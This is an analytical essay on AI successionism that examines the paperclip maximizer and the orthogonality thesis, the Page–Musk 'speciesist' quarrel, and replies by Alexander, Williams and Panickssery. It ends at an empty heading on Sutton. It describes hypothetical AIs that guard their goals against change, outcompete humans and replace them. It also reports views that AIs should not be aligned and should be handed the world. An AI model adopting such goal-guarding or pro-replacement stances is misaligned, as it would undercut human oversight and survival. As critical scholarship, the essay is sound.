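# How prominent successionists respond when pressed on worthless AI successors

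## What a worthless successor is, and how to read an answer about one

Successionism is the view that AI replacing humanity as the leading form of intelligence would be acceptable or good. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), AI researcher Andrew Critch used the word, "for lack of a better term", to mean foreseeing and accepting that machines will lead to human extinction within our lifetimes. Others use the word more broadly. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) includes people who explicitly oppose the torment or destruction of humans, because they remain open to a digital species taking our place.

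Several well-known people hold the view or something close to it. Larry Page co-founded Google. Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from reward. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist, started e/acc, a movement for faster technological progress. Nick Land is a British philosopher who was writing about machines and capitalism before e/acc began. Daniel Faggella writes and runs events about what sort of AI should come after us. The standard objection to all of them is that the AI that replaces humanity might have nothing of value in it.

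### Three claims that travel together

Talk about succession tends to mix the claims that it will happen, that it would be good, and that nobody should resist it. A person can hold any one of these without the others. In *The Silent Consensus*, Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, describes an expectation that he thinks many of his peers in the technology industry share but mostly leave unspoken. They expect companies that run without human labour to outcompete the rest, owners to have every incentive to give up control, and human primacy to end. Ball does not call this a positive vision.

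Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes Sutton as saying that succession to AI is "inevitable" and that "we should not resist" it. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, since death is also inevitable and doctors resist it. It needs a further premise, either that resistance is futile and has downsides or that the outcome is welcome, and these are very different beliefs.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, disputes the view of some technology leaders that AIs are humanity's rightful heirs. He argues that evolution does not work for the good of the species, and that a contest which rewards selfish traits would be bad for AIs as well as for humans. If he is right, outcompeting humans would be poor evidence that AIs deserve to replace them. He adds that building AI as fast as possible would not necessarily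 serve even someone with cosmic ambitions for machines. So a person could think succession good and still want to slow it down.

Only the claim about goodness commits anyone to a view of what the successor is like. Someone who says only that succession is coming has made a forecast, which could come true even if the successor were worthless.

"Handoverism", which Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *Being Against Handoverism*, means planning to let AIs take charge. It differs from successionism because a person could favour it as the least dangerous arrangement for humans, without wanting humans to be replaced.

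### Paperclips, and a society with nobody in it

The usual example of a worthless AI is the paperclip maximizer, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He thinks one could have the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and would resist any attempt to change that goal. This might happen if a well-meaning team of programmers made a big mistake in designing its goal system. The machine would then turn first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

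An obvious protest is that anything so clever would notice how pointless its goal was. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, answers with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The argument starts from a definition. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, and that skill is useful whatever the end happens to be. Intelligence and goals then look like two axes of a graph, with a possible agent at nearly every point. (Only nearly, because a very stupid system might have no room for complicated motives, and a clever one that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay clever.)

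The thesis could hold even if there are moral truths and anyone who fully grasps them feels moved to act on them. A machine could still be superb at planning, which is what would make it dangerous, while lacking the faculty needed to grasp those truths. We also shouldn't expect the machine to drift towards a better goal on its own. An agent that wants paperclips can foresee that it would make fewer of them if it came to want something else, so it has a reason to guard its current goal. Bostrom allows exceptions, such as an agent that already has the goal of becoming compassionate.

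Bostrom says in a footnote that the orthogonality thesis concerns what is logically possible, and does not imply that giving a superintelligence a goal of one's choice would be easy in practice. The thesis gives no probability for a paperclip maximizer. Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe as physical systems, not just as idealised mathematics. Land rejects the thesis. But a question about what would be valuable, rather than what is likely, requires only a coherent case.

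It is unclear whether the paperclip maximizer is worthless, because Bostrom specified its goal but left open whether it feels anything. His 2003 paper refers to the inner conscious life of an artificial intellect "if it has one". Consciousness, or sentience, means having subjective experiences. In *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, VanRullen (2025) treats intelligence and consciousness as separate dimensions, so an extremely capable machine could have no experience at all. He also considers the possibility that advanced reasoning requires consciousness. If it does, an unconscious superintelligence cannot exist, and a paperclip maximizer would have an inner life of some kind. It would then not be absurd to say that a galaxy of contented paperclip-makers is worth something.

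A critic who wants to block that reply needs a different scenario, such as the one in Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). In it, human minds run as software and compete for work. Those that outsource their arithmetic, their language and eventually their decisions to specialised modules gradually outcompete those that do everything themselves. The result resembles a corporation without any people in it. Bostrom calls this an uninhabited society, with plenty of wealth and technology and "nobody there to benefit from it".

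He objects that this society lacks even machines that are conscious and whose welfare matters, not that machines have replaced biological humans. Whether a mind's substrate (the physical material it runs on) is neurons or silicon seems to him to make no fundamental moral difference. On this point, the best-known source of the objection is closer to many successionists than one might expect. He also describes a scenario in which the workers stay conscious but do nothing except drudgery, all to improve the eighth decimal of some measure of output. That world is radically impoverished but not empty, which suggests that consciousness might be necessary for a good successor without being enough.

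A worthless successor is an AI that replaces humanity and whose existence contains nothing *the speaker* would count as valuable. For most people, a paperclip maximizer with no experiences qualifies. Bostrom's uninhabited society may not qualify for someone who values complexity or growth for their own sake, so a critic has to test that person with a different example. For most of us, an AI without experiences would not qualify if it went on to raise and look after conscious beings.

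### The dilemma

Now put the worthless successor to a successionist and ask whether that would be all right too.

Someone who says yes is an unconditional successionist, a person who accepts replacement by whatever AI prevails. This position is consistent, but it means regarding a universe of paperclip factories as an acceptable end to human history, which few people would do. Someone who says no is a conditional successionist, who accepts replacement only if the successor has certain features and so concedes that the kind of successor matters.

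The concession is smaller than critics sometimes suppose. A conditional successionist can still think that humans should give way to the right AI. Faggella openly does, and he calls it a "worthy successor", an AI that one would gladly choose over humanity to decide the future of life. But a conditional successionist can no longer use any argument that would apply equally to whichever AI happened to win, such as that it is more intelligent, that it is the next step, or that it outcompeted us. They also have to say which features a successor must have and give some reason to expect them in the AI that actually arrives. Those features have to be demanding enough, because if an AI only has to keep itself running and spread, the paperclip maximizer qualifies and the view is effectively unconditional.

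A person can decline the choice in at least two ways. One is to deny that a paperclip maximizer could exist, usually on the ground that greater intelligence brings better goals. Someone who argues this way still seems to care whether a successor has good goals, but expects every sufficiently intelligent AI to have them. The other is to say that humans are in no position to judge, since a superintelligence would know better than we do what is worth having. Bostrom partly agrees, writing that a superintelligence could do ethics better than human thinkers to the extent that ethics is a matter of finding things out. But he also says that it would be up to the designers to specify the machine's original motivations, and a machine could know what is good without being motivated to pursue it.

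"A worthless successor is too improbable to worry about" is a fair reply to a question about planning, but it doesn't address whether that outcome would be acceptable.

### Why the extinction question is a different one

Interviewers often ask successionists whether they would mind if humans died out. That question is more dramatic than the one about a worthless successor and gets more quotable answers, but it is about what the world would lose rather than what it would get instead.

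Someone's answer about human extinction doesn't settle their answer about a worthless successor, or vice versa. Sigal Samuel, a reporter at Vox, attended a successionist gathering and summarises the thinking there in *The people who want AI to replace humanity*. By her account, people there thought that AIs could become our moral superiors, so it is wrong to keep them down or even to align them with human values, and we should hand over the world to them even if we go extinct. This view accepts extinction, but it does so because of moral superiority, which a paperclip maximizer lacks. Their support for a successor therefore seems conditional on its moral worth, and an interviewer who asked only about extinction would have missed that condition.

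A speaker can promise that humans will survive and still leave a worthless AI in charge of nearly everything. Bostrom distinguishes two ways of being outcompeted. The losers may run out of resources and die out, or they may live on indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, as a shrinking fraction of the population with a shrinking share of the wealth. A promise of survival therefore leaves open who or what holds the rest. For the same reason, sorting successionists into moderates and extremists, as *Reframing AI Loss of Control* does, doesn't help much if the moderates are simply those who rule out harm to humans, because someone can rule out harm and still require nothing of the successor.

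From conversations with hundreds of colleagues, Critch thinks that more than 1% of AI developers, and maybe as many as 10%, feel okay with causing human extinction in the service of other goals. Many have told him that humanity probably doesn't deserve to survive and that AI should replace it. His estimate is alarming if even roughly right, but it does not separate colleagues who want a conscious and flourishing AI to replace us from those who would accept any successor. Answers about extinction also depend on how people imagine it happening. People who would accept a slow decline in births over centuries may well refuse a massacre, and a question that mentions only extinction does not distinguish between the two.

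### Finding the condition inside a reason

Most speakers do not list their conditions. They give a reason, and often the reason holds only if the successor has a certain feature. When the speaker does not state that feature as a requirement, it is an implied condition.

To find an implied condition, a reader can remove one feature from the successor, leave everything else unchanged, and check whether the speaker's reason still supports the verdict (that we should accept the successor, or be glad of it). The features worth trying are consciousness, curiosity, descent from humans and peaceful arrival, since successionists' reasons seem to depend on these most often. If the reason no longer supports the verdict, the feature was an implied condition. If it still does, only the speaker can say whether they don't need the feature, or whether their reason would also justify successors they would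 reject and their verdict rests on another, unstated reason.

*Why They Disagree* (2025) lays out opinions about AI risk as chains of premises. In one chain, spacecraft run by AI carry a time capsule of our DNA and learning away from Earth, so that some trace of us outlasts our end here. This argument depends on a connection with humans, because without one the capsule would have nothing to preserve. The AI must carry the capsule faithfully, but it doesn't need to be conscious to do so.

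A harder case is a made-up but typical claim, "AIs are our children, so we should be glad when they take over." The comparison goes back to the roboticist Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988). Moravec welcomed a post-biological future in which the machines that supplant us, "the children of our minds", would flourish.

Descent from humans is an easy condition to identify, because calling the AI our child very nearly states it. An AI that arrived from another star would not be our child, so the reason would not apply to it.

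Curiosity makes no difference. Parents are glad of incurious children.

The sentence is less clear about whether a successor must be conscious, because "children" can mean two things. If it means whatever we have made, then a paperclip maximizer is our child too, and by this reasoning we should be glad of it, which hardly anyone who uses the comparison would accept. If it means what it means in a family, then a child is somebody whose life can go well or badly, and consciousness is an implied condition. The sentence sounds persuasive because the first meaning is plainly true of anything we build, while the second evokes the warmth we feel toward children.

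It also matters whether the successors arrive peacefully. The comparison with children is comforting because parents ordinarily die of old age and their children carry on. Children who murder their parents are still their children, but that succession is no longer something to be glad about. Being glad that one's children exist is also very different from being glad that they replace everybody. Critch makes this point about what he calls "AI parentism". He says that seeing AIs as humanity's children does not necessarily lead to accepting the sacrifice of humanity, though he has met people for whom it seems a natural conclusion.

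The economist Robin Hanson holds a version of the idea that avoids the double meaning. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* he argues that AIs are literally our descendants, in the sense used in the general theory of Darwinian selection, because they inherit our culture. He accepts the odd consequence that pebbles you kick into other pebbles also produce descendants of a sort, as do computer viruses and novels. The descendants most worth indulging, he says, inherit more of your features, need your support most, do least harm to your other descendants and are likely to spread widely. Consciousness isn't among the criteria he states there, so an AI with no experiences could score well on all of them. A paperclip maximizer trained on human culture would inherit a good deal and would certainly spread, but it would do badly on harm to other descendants, since it would turn them into paperclips. Hanson's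 criteria therefore favour, to some degree, a fairly peaceful arrival.

The test has limits because an implied condition is the reader's inference, and the speaker might reject it. People talk loosely, especially on stage or at a party, and may use a word like "children" for effect without meaning it as a condition. Removing one feature at a time will also miss cases where either of two features would have been enough on its own.

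The speaker may also have other reasons, or motives that are not reasons at all. Critch's list of attitudes behind successionism includes anger at humanity and fixation on one's own goals, neither of which depends on what the AI is like. Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* examines why successionist ideas spread, leaving aside whether they are true. He suggests that thinking about the risks of AI is painful, and that a story in which replacement is no catastrophe relieves the pain. He may be right about many people, but his explanation doesn't help us work out what their stated reasons require of the AI.

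### What kind of record an answer comes from

The test depends on single words, so the best evidence is a full transcript or recording, or the speaker's own published text. These show what the question was, including whether it concerned extinction or a worthless successor, and whether the speaker qualified the answer a few sentences later.

Quotation by a reporter comes next. The words are probably accurate, but the reporter chose which ones to include. Truthdig's article quotes only a fragment of Sutton's remark, that AIs might "displace us from existence", so readers can't tell from it whether he attached a condition. Samuel's piece is limited in a different way. The organisers let her in on condition that she quote only the keynote speakers by name, so her readers depend on description for everyone else in the room.

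The recollection of a third party who was present ranks below that. People remember the gist of a conversation but forget the exact wording, which is most of what we want here. An opponent's recollection is the weakest, even if the opponent is honest, because people remember the line that shocked them and forget the sentence that softened it. Someone who has retold a quarrel for years will also have settled on the version that makes it worth retelling. If such an account is the only source, it can support at most a claim about what the speaker may have meant, and the absence of a condition in it is hardly evidence that the speaker had none.

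## Larry Page and the charge of speciesism

Nearly everything the public knows about Larry Page's view of succession comes from other people's accounts of an argument he had with Elon Musk, then a close friend. At a party in Napa Valley, they argued over whether AI would replace humans, and Page accused Musk of speciesism, which means giving a being's interests less weight because of its species. Musk now says OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, exists because of this insult.

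### Four accounts of the quarrel

The physicist Max Tegmark, a guest at the party, published the first account of it in *Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017), which gives the date as 18 July 2015. Over dinner he and Page discussed whether machines would necessarily be conscious, which Page argued was a red herring. Later that night Page and Musk began a long debate as onlookers gathered. Page held that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that if we let digital minds be free, rather than trying to stop or enslave them, the outcome is almost certain to be good. He also thought life ought to spread through the galaxy and could only do so in digital form. His main worries were that paranoia about AI would delay this, or that the military would take over AI.

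Musk's biographer, Isaacson (2023), tells it differently in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, placing the argument at Musk's birthday party in 2013. Musk warned that without safeguards AI might make our species irrelevant or even extinct. Page asked why it would matter if machines someday surpassed humans in intelligence, even in consciousness, since that would simply be the next stage of evolution. Musk answered that human consciousness was a precious flicker of light in the universe. Page thought this sentimental and asked why consciousness would not be just as valuable in a machine that could replicate it. He then called Musk a "specist", and Musk replied, "Well, yes, I am pro-human."

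In *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times investigation from December 2023, Metz, Weise and colleagues describe a 2015 argument between Page and Musk. The two men sat by a fire pit on the first night of a three-day party for Musk's 44th birthday, and some of the 30 or more guests gathered to listen. Page predicted that humans would merge with intelligent machines, and that one day many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and the best would win. Musk said that in that case we were doomed, because the machines would destroy humanity. Page insisted that people should pursue his utopia anyway, and finally called Musk a "specieist".

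Musk told the story again on 28 April 2026, when he testified in Oakland in his lawsuit against OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its charitable mission. He had told it in interviews and to Isaacson, but never under oath, as TechCrunch's *At his OpenAI trial, Musk relitigates an old friendship* notes. The fullest quotation is in a wire report that ran as The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission* and as Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026). Musk testified that he asked Page, "What if AI wipes out all humans?", and that Page said this "would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives". Musk called that insane, and Page called him a speciesist. Roytburg's report on the same testimony, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (2026), dates the conversation to 2015.

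| | Tegmark | Isaacson | Metz and colleagues | Musk's testimony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the quarrel | 18 July 2015 | Musk's birthday party, 2013 | July 2015, Musk's 44th birthday party | 2015 |
| Place | Napa Valley, by a pool | Napa Valley | Napa Valley, by a fire pit and pool | Reports of the testimony give none |
| Page's case for AI | Next step in cosmic evolution; free digital minds will almost certainly turn out well | Next stage of evolution | Humans merge with machines; the best intelligence wins | AI will bring utopia |
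| Page on machine consciousness | Whether machines would necessarily have it is a red herring | Just as valuable as ours, if a machine could replicate it | Nothing | Nothing |
| Page on human extinction | Nothing | Asks why it would matter if machines surpassed us | Wants to pursue his utopia despite Musk's warning | "Fine", so long as AI survives |
| The insult | "Specieist", used more than once | "Specist" | "Specieist", at the end | "Speciesist", after Musk calls the view insane |

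In all four accounts, Page calls Musk a speciesist and welcomes a future in which AI overtakes humans. He explicitly accepts human extinction only in Musk's testimony.

The two dates may refer to two separate arguments. Isaacson writes that Musk raised the dangers of AI almost obsessively in late-night conversations with Page, so they could easily have quarrelled at one party in 2013 and again at another in 2015. In his account, the quarrel also has to come before the end of 2013, because he uses it to explain why Musk was dismayed to hear then that Google planned to buy the AI company DeepMind. But it would be a coincidence for the same unusual insult to come up at two Napa Valley birthday parties. It seems at least as likely that the famous argument happened once, in 2015, and that Isaacson or his source gave it an earlier date.

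### How far to trust the record

Page has not published his own account, and he did not respond when the Wall Street Journal asked for his view in 2025. His silence is weak evidence either way, because he may not want to reopen a quarrel with Elon Musk.

The closest thing to a statement from Page himself is a remark he made at a TED event in 2014, when he told the interviewer Charlie Rose that he would rather give his money to Musk than to charity. According to Fortune (2023), his reason was that Musk wanted to go to Mars "to back up humanity", which Page called "a worthy goal". If Isaacson's date is right, Page said this after the quarrel. The remark is weak evidence because he was complimenting a friend's company, but it suggests that he cared whether humanity survived.

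Tegmark is the best witness. He was there, he wrote his account within about two years, and he plainly likes Page, whom he describes as thoughtful and soft-spoken. He isn't neutral, since he co-founded the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, and Musk had given it $10 million earlier in 2015. A bigger problem is that he summarises the debate, and the insult is the only word he quotes from it. "Digital utopianism" is his own label for Page's position.

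Metz and colleagues spoke to two people who had been at the party but do not name them. Tegmark could be one of them, which would make the newspaper's account less independent of his than it looks.

Isaacson doesn't say who told him about the argument, but his account is probably Musk's version, because he talked with Musk at length for the book and Musk has the best lines in the scene. If so, two of the four accounts come from Musk's side.

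Musk's testimony is the most damaging account and the least reliable. He was describing a conversation almost eleven years old, in a suit where it helped him to show that he had founded OpenAI out of fear for humanity. His claim that Page called extinction "fine" does not appear in the other three accounts, including the one that probably came from Musk himself. The claim could still be true. But Page could also have made a remark like the one in Isaacson, where Musk warns of extinction and Page asks why it would matter if machines surpassed us. Musk could have heard indifference in that question and, after years of retelling, honestly remembered it as "fine".

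Even the wording of the testimony is a little uncertain. The Indian Express quotes Musk as saying that the reason OpenAI exists "is because" Page insulted him, while Aaj News prints "is that" in the same quotation. The difference is harmless here, but someone changed a word in the quotation, and our reading of what Page requires of an AI can depend on a single word.

The trial did little to settle any of this. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt attacked Musk's picture of himself as a champion of safety and asked whether anyone but Musk had ever claimed that his 2015 meeting with President Obama was about AI safety. The quarrel with Page, unlike that meeting, has other witnesses. Three days of questions had cast some doubt on Musk's version of events, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Trial Against OpenAI Hits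 Some Rough Spots in First Week* (2026). Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* that the jury rejected his suit in May. But the suit was about OpenAI's turn to profit, so the jury could reject it without deciding what Page said to Musk at a party.

Musk has also given more than one reason for the end of the friendship. Metz and colleagues report that he later called the insult "the last straw". In court, he said that Page refused to speak to him again after Musk hired the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever away from Google. According to *At his OpenAI trial, Musk relitigates an old friendship*, Fortune magazine still listed the two in 2016 among business leaders who were secretly best friends. A dispute over hiring is a more ordinary reason to end a friendship than a disagreement about the destiny of life, but it makes a less compelling story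 about the founding of OpenAI.

Accounts of the quarrel have started to merge. The writer Scott Alexander begins his essay *Should the Future Be Human?* by quoting a press report of it. In the quotation, which SSC Podcast (2024) reproduces, only an ellipsis separates Page's accusation at the 2015 party from Musk's "pro-human" reply. That reply comes from Isaacson, who dates it to 2013. A reader would take the two lines for one exchange on one evening. Perhaps they were, but nobody who was there has described them that way in print.

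There is good evidence that Page called Musk a speciesist and expected free AIs to turn out well, and fair evidence that he thought a conscious machine would be as valuable as a conscious human. The only evidence that he called human extinction fine is one opponent's memory.

### What Page's reasons need the AI to be

Nobody in these accounts asked Page whether he would accept a worthless successor. Musk came closest when, by Tegmark's account, he kept asking Page to clarify his arguments, and in particular to explain why he was so confident that digital life would not destroy everything we care about. Tegmark records no answer. He reports in his next sentence that Page "at times" accused Musk of speciesism, but doesn't say that this was Page's reply. The accusation would not have answered the question, because Musk had asked what an AI would do, and his own bias has no effect on that.

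Without an answer, we have to look for implied conditions in his reasons.

Page's remark about replicated consciousness, reported by Isaacson, is the clearest sign that he is a conditional successionist. If consciousness is what makes a machine as valuable as we are, then an AI without it, such as a paperclip maximizer with no experiences, has no claim on that ground. But Page was answering Musk, who had just said that consciousness was the precious thing. When Page replied that a machine might have it too, he may have been arguing from Musk's premise without sharing it, and meant only that Musk, by his own standards, had no reason to object.

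The other reason in the same conversation, that being overtaken would be the next stage of evolution, sets almost no standard for the successor. Evolution has produced tapeworms, so being its next stage doesn't make something worthwhile. If whatever comes next is acceptable because it comes next, then a paperclip maximizer that displaced us would be acceptable too. Page's prediction to Musk that the best intelligence would win is similar, but "best" could mean two things. If the best intelligence is the one that wins, the prediction is true of any winner, including a worthless one. If it is the wisest or the kindest, Page was predicting that wisdom and kindness win contests for resources, a large claim that Dan Hendrycks's argument about natural selection gives us reason to doubt.

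Page hopes that life will spread through the galaxy, but what this means depends on what counts as life. Tegmark uses "Life 3.0" for life that can design both its own hardware and its own software. A paperclip maximizer that redesigned its own circuits and programs could qualify, and it would spread through the galaxy. Page may have meant something richer by "life." But if he wanted the galaxy full of life because living things can enjoy it, then the future he wanted again requires consciousness, and the question of whether machines would be conscious is hard to dismiss as a red herring.

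That remark is the main evidence on the other side, and it is ambiguous. Tegmark and Page were discussing whether machines would *necessarily* be conscious. Page might have thought that consciousness doesn't matter, and so been willing to accept an AI that feels nothing. He might have thought that it matters a great deal but that we don't need a guarantee, because advanced AIs will be conscious in practice. Or, like many engineers, he may have found the topic a distraction from the engineering. Only in the first case would he be indifferent to whether the machines are conscious, and we can't tell from one reported phrase which he meant.

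Page spoke of not enslaving digital minds, which suggests he thought of each as somebody, since only somebody can be enslaved. In Tegmark's paraphrase, he also called the outcome of leaving them free "almost certain to be good." That judgment requires a standard that an outcome could fail to meet, so Page seems to have accepted that a bad AI future was possible in principle, while thinking it very unlikely.

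This makes it seem more likely that Page doesn't expect paperclips than that he would welcome them. He avoided the dilemma by predicting that it wouldn't arise. His argument therefore depends entirely on that prediction, and the accounts give no support for it beyond his confidence. If Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right, freeing a digital mind just gives it more scope to pursue whatever goal it already has, which would be good if the goal were good. Musk asked for a reason to believe the prediction but got no answer.

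The Wall Street Journal essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* attributes the same mixture of views to others who share Page's outlook. It says they consider biological consciousness worth no more than digital consciousness will be, and that they also hold a version of "might makes right". These views don't fit together well, because an AI could win and still be worthless if value depends on consciousness, whereas "might makes right" makes consciousness irrelevant.

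### Testing the charge

The charge of speciesism was made about the treatment of animals before it was made about AI. The philosopher Peter Singer made it famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975), where he argued that a being's suffering counts as much as the like suffering of any other being. In his view, discounting a pig's suffering because it is a pig is the same kind of mistake as discounting a person's suffering because of race. Singer held that a being has interests only if it can suffer or enjoy things, which is why a boy can wrong a mouse by kicking it along the road but cannot wrong a stone.

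Apply this to AI and the charge needs several things to be true at once.

For the charge of speciesism to apply, the AI must first have interests. If it has experiences, it can suffer, and someone who ignores its suffering because it runs on silicon is making the mistake that Singer describes. If it has no experiences, it has no interests, like the stone. Humans can frustrate the goal of a paperclip maximizer without experiences, but nothing is bad *for* it when they do. Some philosophers think that having goals is enough for having interests, but this has the awkward implication that beating a chess program wrongs it slightly.

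Explanations of Page's insult differ on whether the AI in question has interests. Axios takes it to mean that Musk cares more about humans than about "a potentially sentient AI". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026) does not mention sentience and describes Page as objecting that Musk put the survival of humanity above that of AI. Tegmark describes the fault as treating some life forms as inferior just because they were made of silicon rather than carbon. His version is the easiest to defend, since it is hard to see how carbon could matter morally in itself. It also shows how limited the charge is, because someone could agree about carbon and still object to a machine that feels nothing.

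The charge of speciesism also requires that the accused discount the AI *because* of its species. It is unclear from Musk's remark about the flicker of light whether he did. He may have valued human consciousness because it is consciousness, and feared that machines would end it and leave none behind. That is not speciesism, and it is a reasonable fear about a paperclip maximizer. Or he may have valued it because it is human. Page's question about a conscious machine was a good way to find out, since it keeps the consciousness and changes the species. By answering that he was pro-human and liked humanity, Musk accepted the charge. He would have had the better of the argument if he had said that he would care about such a machine too but saw no reason to expect one.

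Even if the AI is conscious and the bias is real, it doesn't follow that AI may replace us. Equal consideration means that human and AI interests count equally, and humans have a strong interest in not dying. People who reject racism don't conclude that one race should be glad to make way for another. To justify replacement, a successionist needs the further premise that it is all right to destroy some beings if better-off or more numerous ones take their place. Some utilitarians accept that premise. Most people reject it for humans, and they can reject it for both humans and AIs without being speciesist.

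Musk and Page were arguing about AIs that nobody had built. A couple who decide not to have a child don't wrong the child they might have had, and on most views the same holds for a company that decides not to build a conscious machine. The charge of speciesism would be much stronger once such machines existed and somebody proposed to switch them off or put them to forced labour.

An accusation of speciesism only makes sense if there is a victim, so anyone who sincerely makes it on behalf of AIs is assuming they will have whatever gives a being moral claims. For Singer, that is the capacity to suffer and enjoy. If Page thought consciousness was irrelevant, he would need another basis for moral claims, most obviously intelligence. But ranking beings by intelligence would place a clever machine above most adults and any adult above an infant, and opponents of speciesism have argued against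 such rankings for decades. The accusation therefore suggests that Page was imagining conscious AIs, though he may just have wanted to annoy his friend.

### Accepting the premise and asking what the AI would need

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, concedes a good deal to Page in *Should the Future Be Human?* by not insisting that the future belong to our species. He asks what AIs would have to be like for him to be content to hand the future over to them, and whether the AIs we are likely to build would be like that.

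Alexander argues early on that humans and machines won't merge by default, though a merger would make the question less painful. Surgeons could already put some of our tools inside us, but people have never merged with their swords, cars or laptops because it would be a terrible idea. Joining a brain to an AI is also technically harder than building an AI alone, so the unmerged AI will probably come first. If he is right, Page's prediction at the fire pit gives humans little hope of being part of the future.

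He next considers whether AIs would be conscious. If we are lucky, he says, consciousness comes with information processing in general, and anything clever enough to outcompete us will be at least as conscious as we are. If we are unlucky, only a few kinds of information processing produce it, and a very capable AI could have none. He notes that human consciousness seems closely tied to brain waves, and that today's AIs have nothing like them.

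He would also be more willing to accept AIs as successors if they were distinct individuals. Many copies of a model already run at once, which is a promising start, but many of them working together might be more like a hive mind than a nation.

Art, science, philosophy and curiosity may not all appear in an AI successor. Almost any capable AI would have some of them, since even a paperclip maximizer has to study physics to build better factories. But if humans make music because of accidents in how our brains evolved, or make art partly to impress each other, an AI with a different history could lack both. Hard optimisation for a single goal might also remove them if they did appear.

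Alexander would be uneasy even about an AI that met all of these criteria. He imagines an alien fleet coming to kill us and take the solar system. The aliens may be conscious individuals with a fine literature, but we would still feel entitled to fight them. He would be most willing to accept replacement by AIs that did not want to replace us by force. Unlike the other criteria, this one concerns the AI's conduct rather than what it is like inside.

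A successionist could object that Alexander's conditions are still speciesist, because a human's list of valuable things will tend to contain things that humans like, and AI successors may have no need for music. The objection has some force against music and perhaps against individuality, since a contented hive mind isn't obviously worse than a contented nation. It doesn't work against consciousness, which Page's own charge requires, or against the condition about force, because the reasons killing people is wrong don't depend on the killer's species.

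Page could therefore largely accept Alexander's reply. It shifts the dispute from values to forecasts, and somebody who is "almost certain" of a forecast should give an argument for it.

### Defending the preference for humans

The other reply is to admit the preference for humans but deny that it is a fault. Musk gave this reply in one line. The philosopher Bernard Williams had already made the case at length in *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published posthumously in 2006.

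Williams thinks it is confused to suppose that humans might matter more than other creatures from the point of view of the universe, because the universe has no point of view. Humans are neither important nor unimportant to it. Things matter to us as humans, living among other humans, with practices built around human lives. Giving someone special weight because she is human is not a mistake about our cosmic rank, since nobody has one. We can still care about the suffering of animals, as many humans do, but that is also a human concern.

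He then argues that the preference works differently from racism. In his view, racists seldom give "he's white" as a reason by itself. They also claim, falsely and as a cover, that the other group is stupid or dangerous. But people openly give "she's a human being" on its own as a reason to pull a stranger out of a river, and others understand it at once.

Williams's final case closely fits the successionist debate. Visitors arrive from space who are benevolent, fair-minded and much wiser than we are, and they conclude after careful study that the world would go better without us. Some humans find the reasoning persuasive and want to cooperate. Williams thinks the only question left to ask these humans is whose side they are on. He rejects siding with the visitors even though, unlike paperclip maximizers, they are about as worthy as successors could be.

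Nina Panickssery, an AI researcher, makes a plainer version of the argument in *Why I am not a successionist* (2025). Her opponents tend to assume she holds a theory that only biological humans have value, and they ask her to justify it. She agrees that such a theory would be hard to justify, but says she doesn't hold it. She objects to succession because she prefers her own kind, just as she prefers her family to strangers with similar traits. She would not have her relatives sterilised or killed so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place. She says successionists ask us to give up this preference entirely.

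She would accept a very gradual improvement of humanity in which each generation gives rise to the next and approves of it, as our ancestors gradually became us. She illustrates the kind of replacement she rejects with chimpanzees that farm llamas. The llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. Nobody suffers much, and the llamas may be better than the chimpanzees ever were, but she thinks the chimpanzees had every reason to object. She also grants that if human extinction were nearly inevitable, it would be worth trying to build a worthy AI to come after us. So she too distinguishes between better and worse successors, but she wouldn't choose even the best of them over us.

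The obvious successionist answer is that people have used this form of argument before, saying "I prefer my own kind" to excuse segregation, conquest and much petty cruelty, usually while claiming that the preference is natural. Evolution explains why we have a preference, but that doesn't show we should act on it, since evolution probably gave us a suspicion of strangers too. Singer replied to Williams in this spirit in *Speciesism and Moral Status* (2009). He points out that we have heard people ask "Which side are you on?" in wars and ethnic conflicts, where they use the question to demand solidarity and make doubt look like treason.

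This is a serious answer, and Williams's contrast with racism doesn't fully rebut it. Some bigots offer excuses, but many have been content with "he isn't one of us". If being open and widely shared were enough to justify a preference, theirs would have been justified in any town where nearly everyone agreed with them.

A better defence is based on what the preference permits. Parents may feed their own child before a stranger's, but they may not poison the stranger's child to improve their own child's prospects. Racism is at its worst when it licenses harm to people who already exist, such as taking their land or freedom. Humans who decline to build their replacements take nothing from anyone, and humans who resist being killed are defending themselves. Panickssery's preference requires only that humans may do these two things, so one can accept it and still condemn nearly everything that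 partiality has been used to excuse.

The defence weakens if conscious AIs come to exist in large numbers. They would be strangers with claims of their own, and "I prefer my own kind" would be a poor reason to deny them fair treatment, though it might still justify not giving them everything.

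## Richard Sutton's talks on why succession is inevitable

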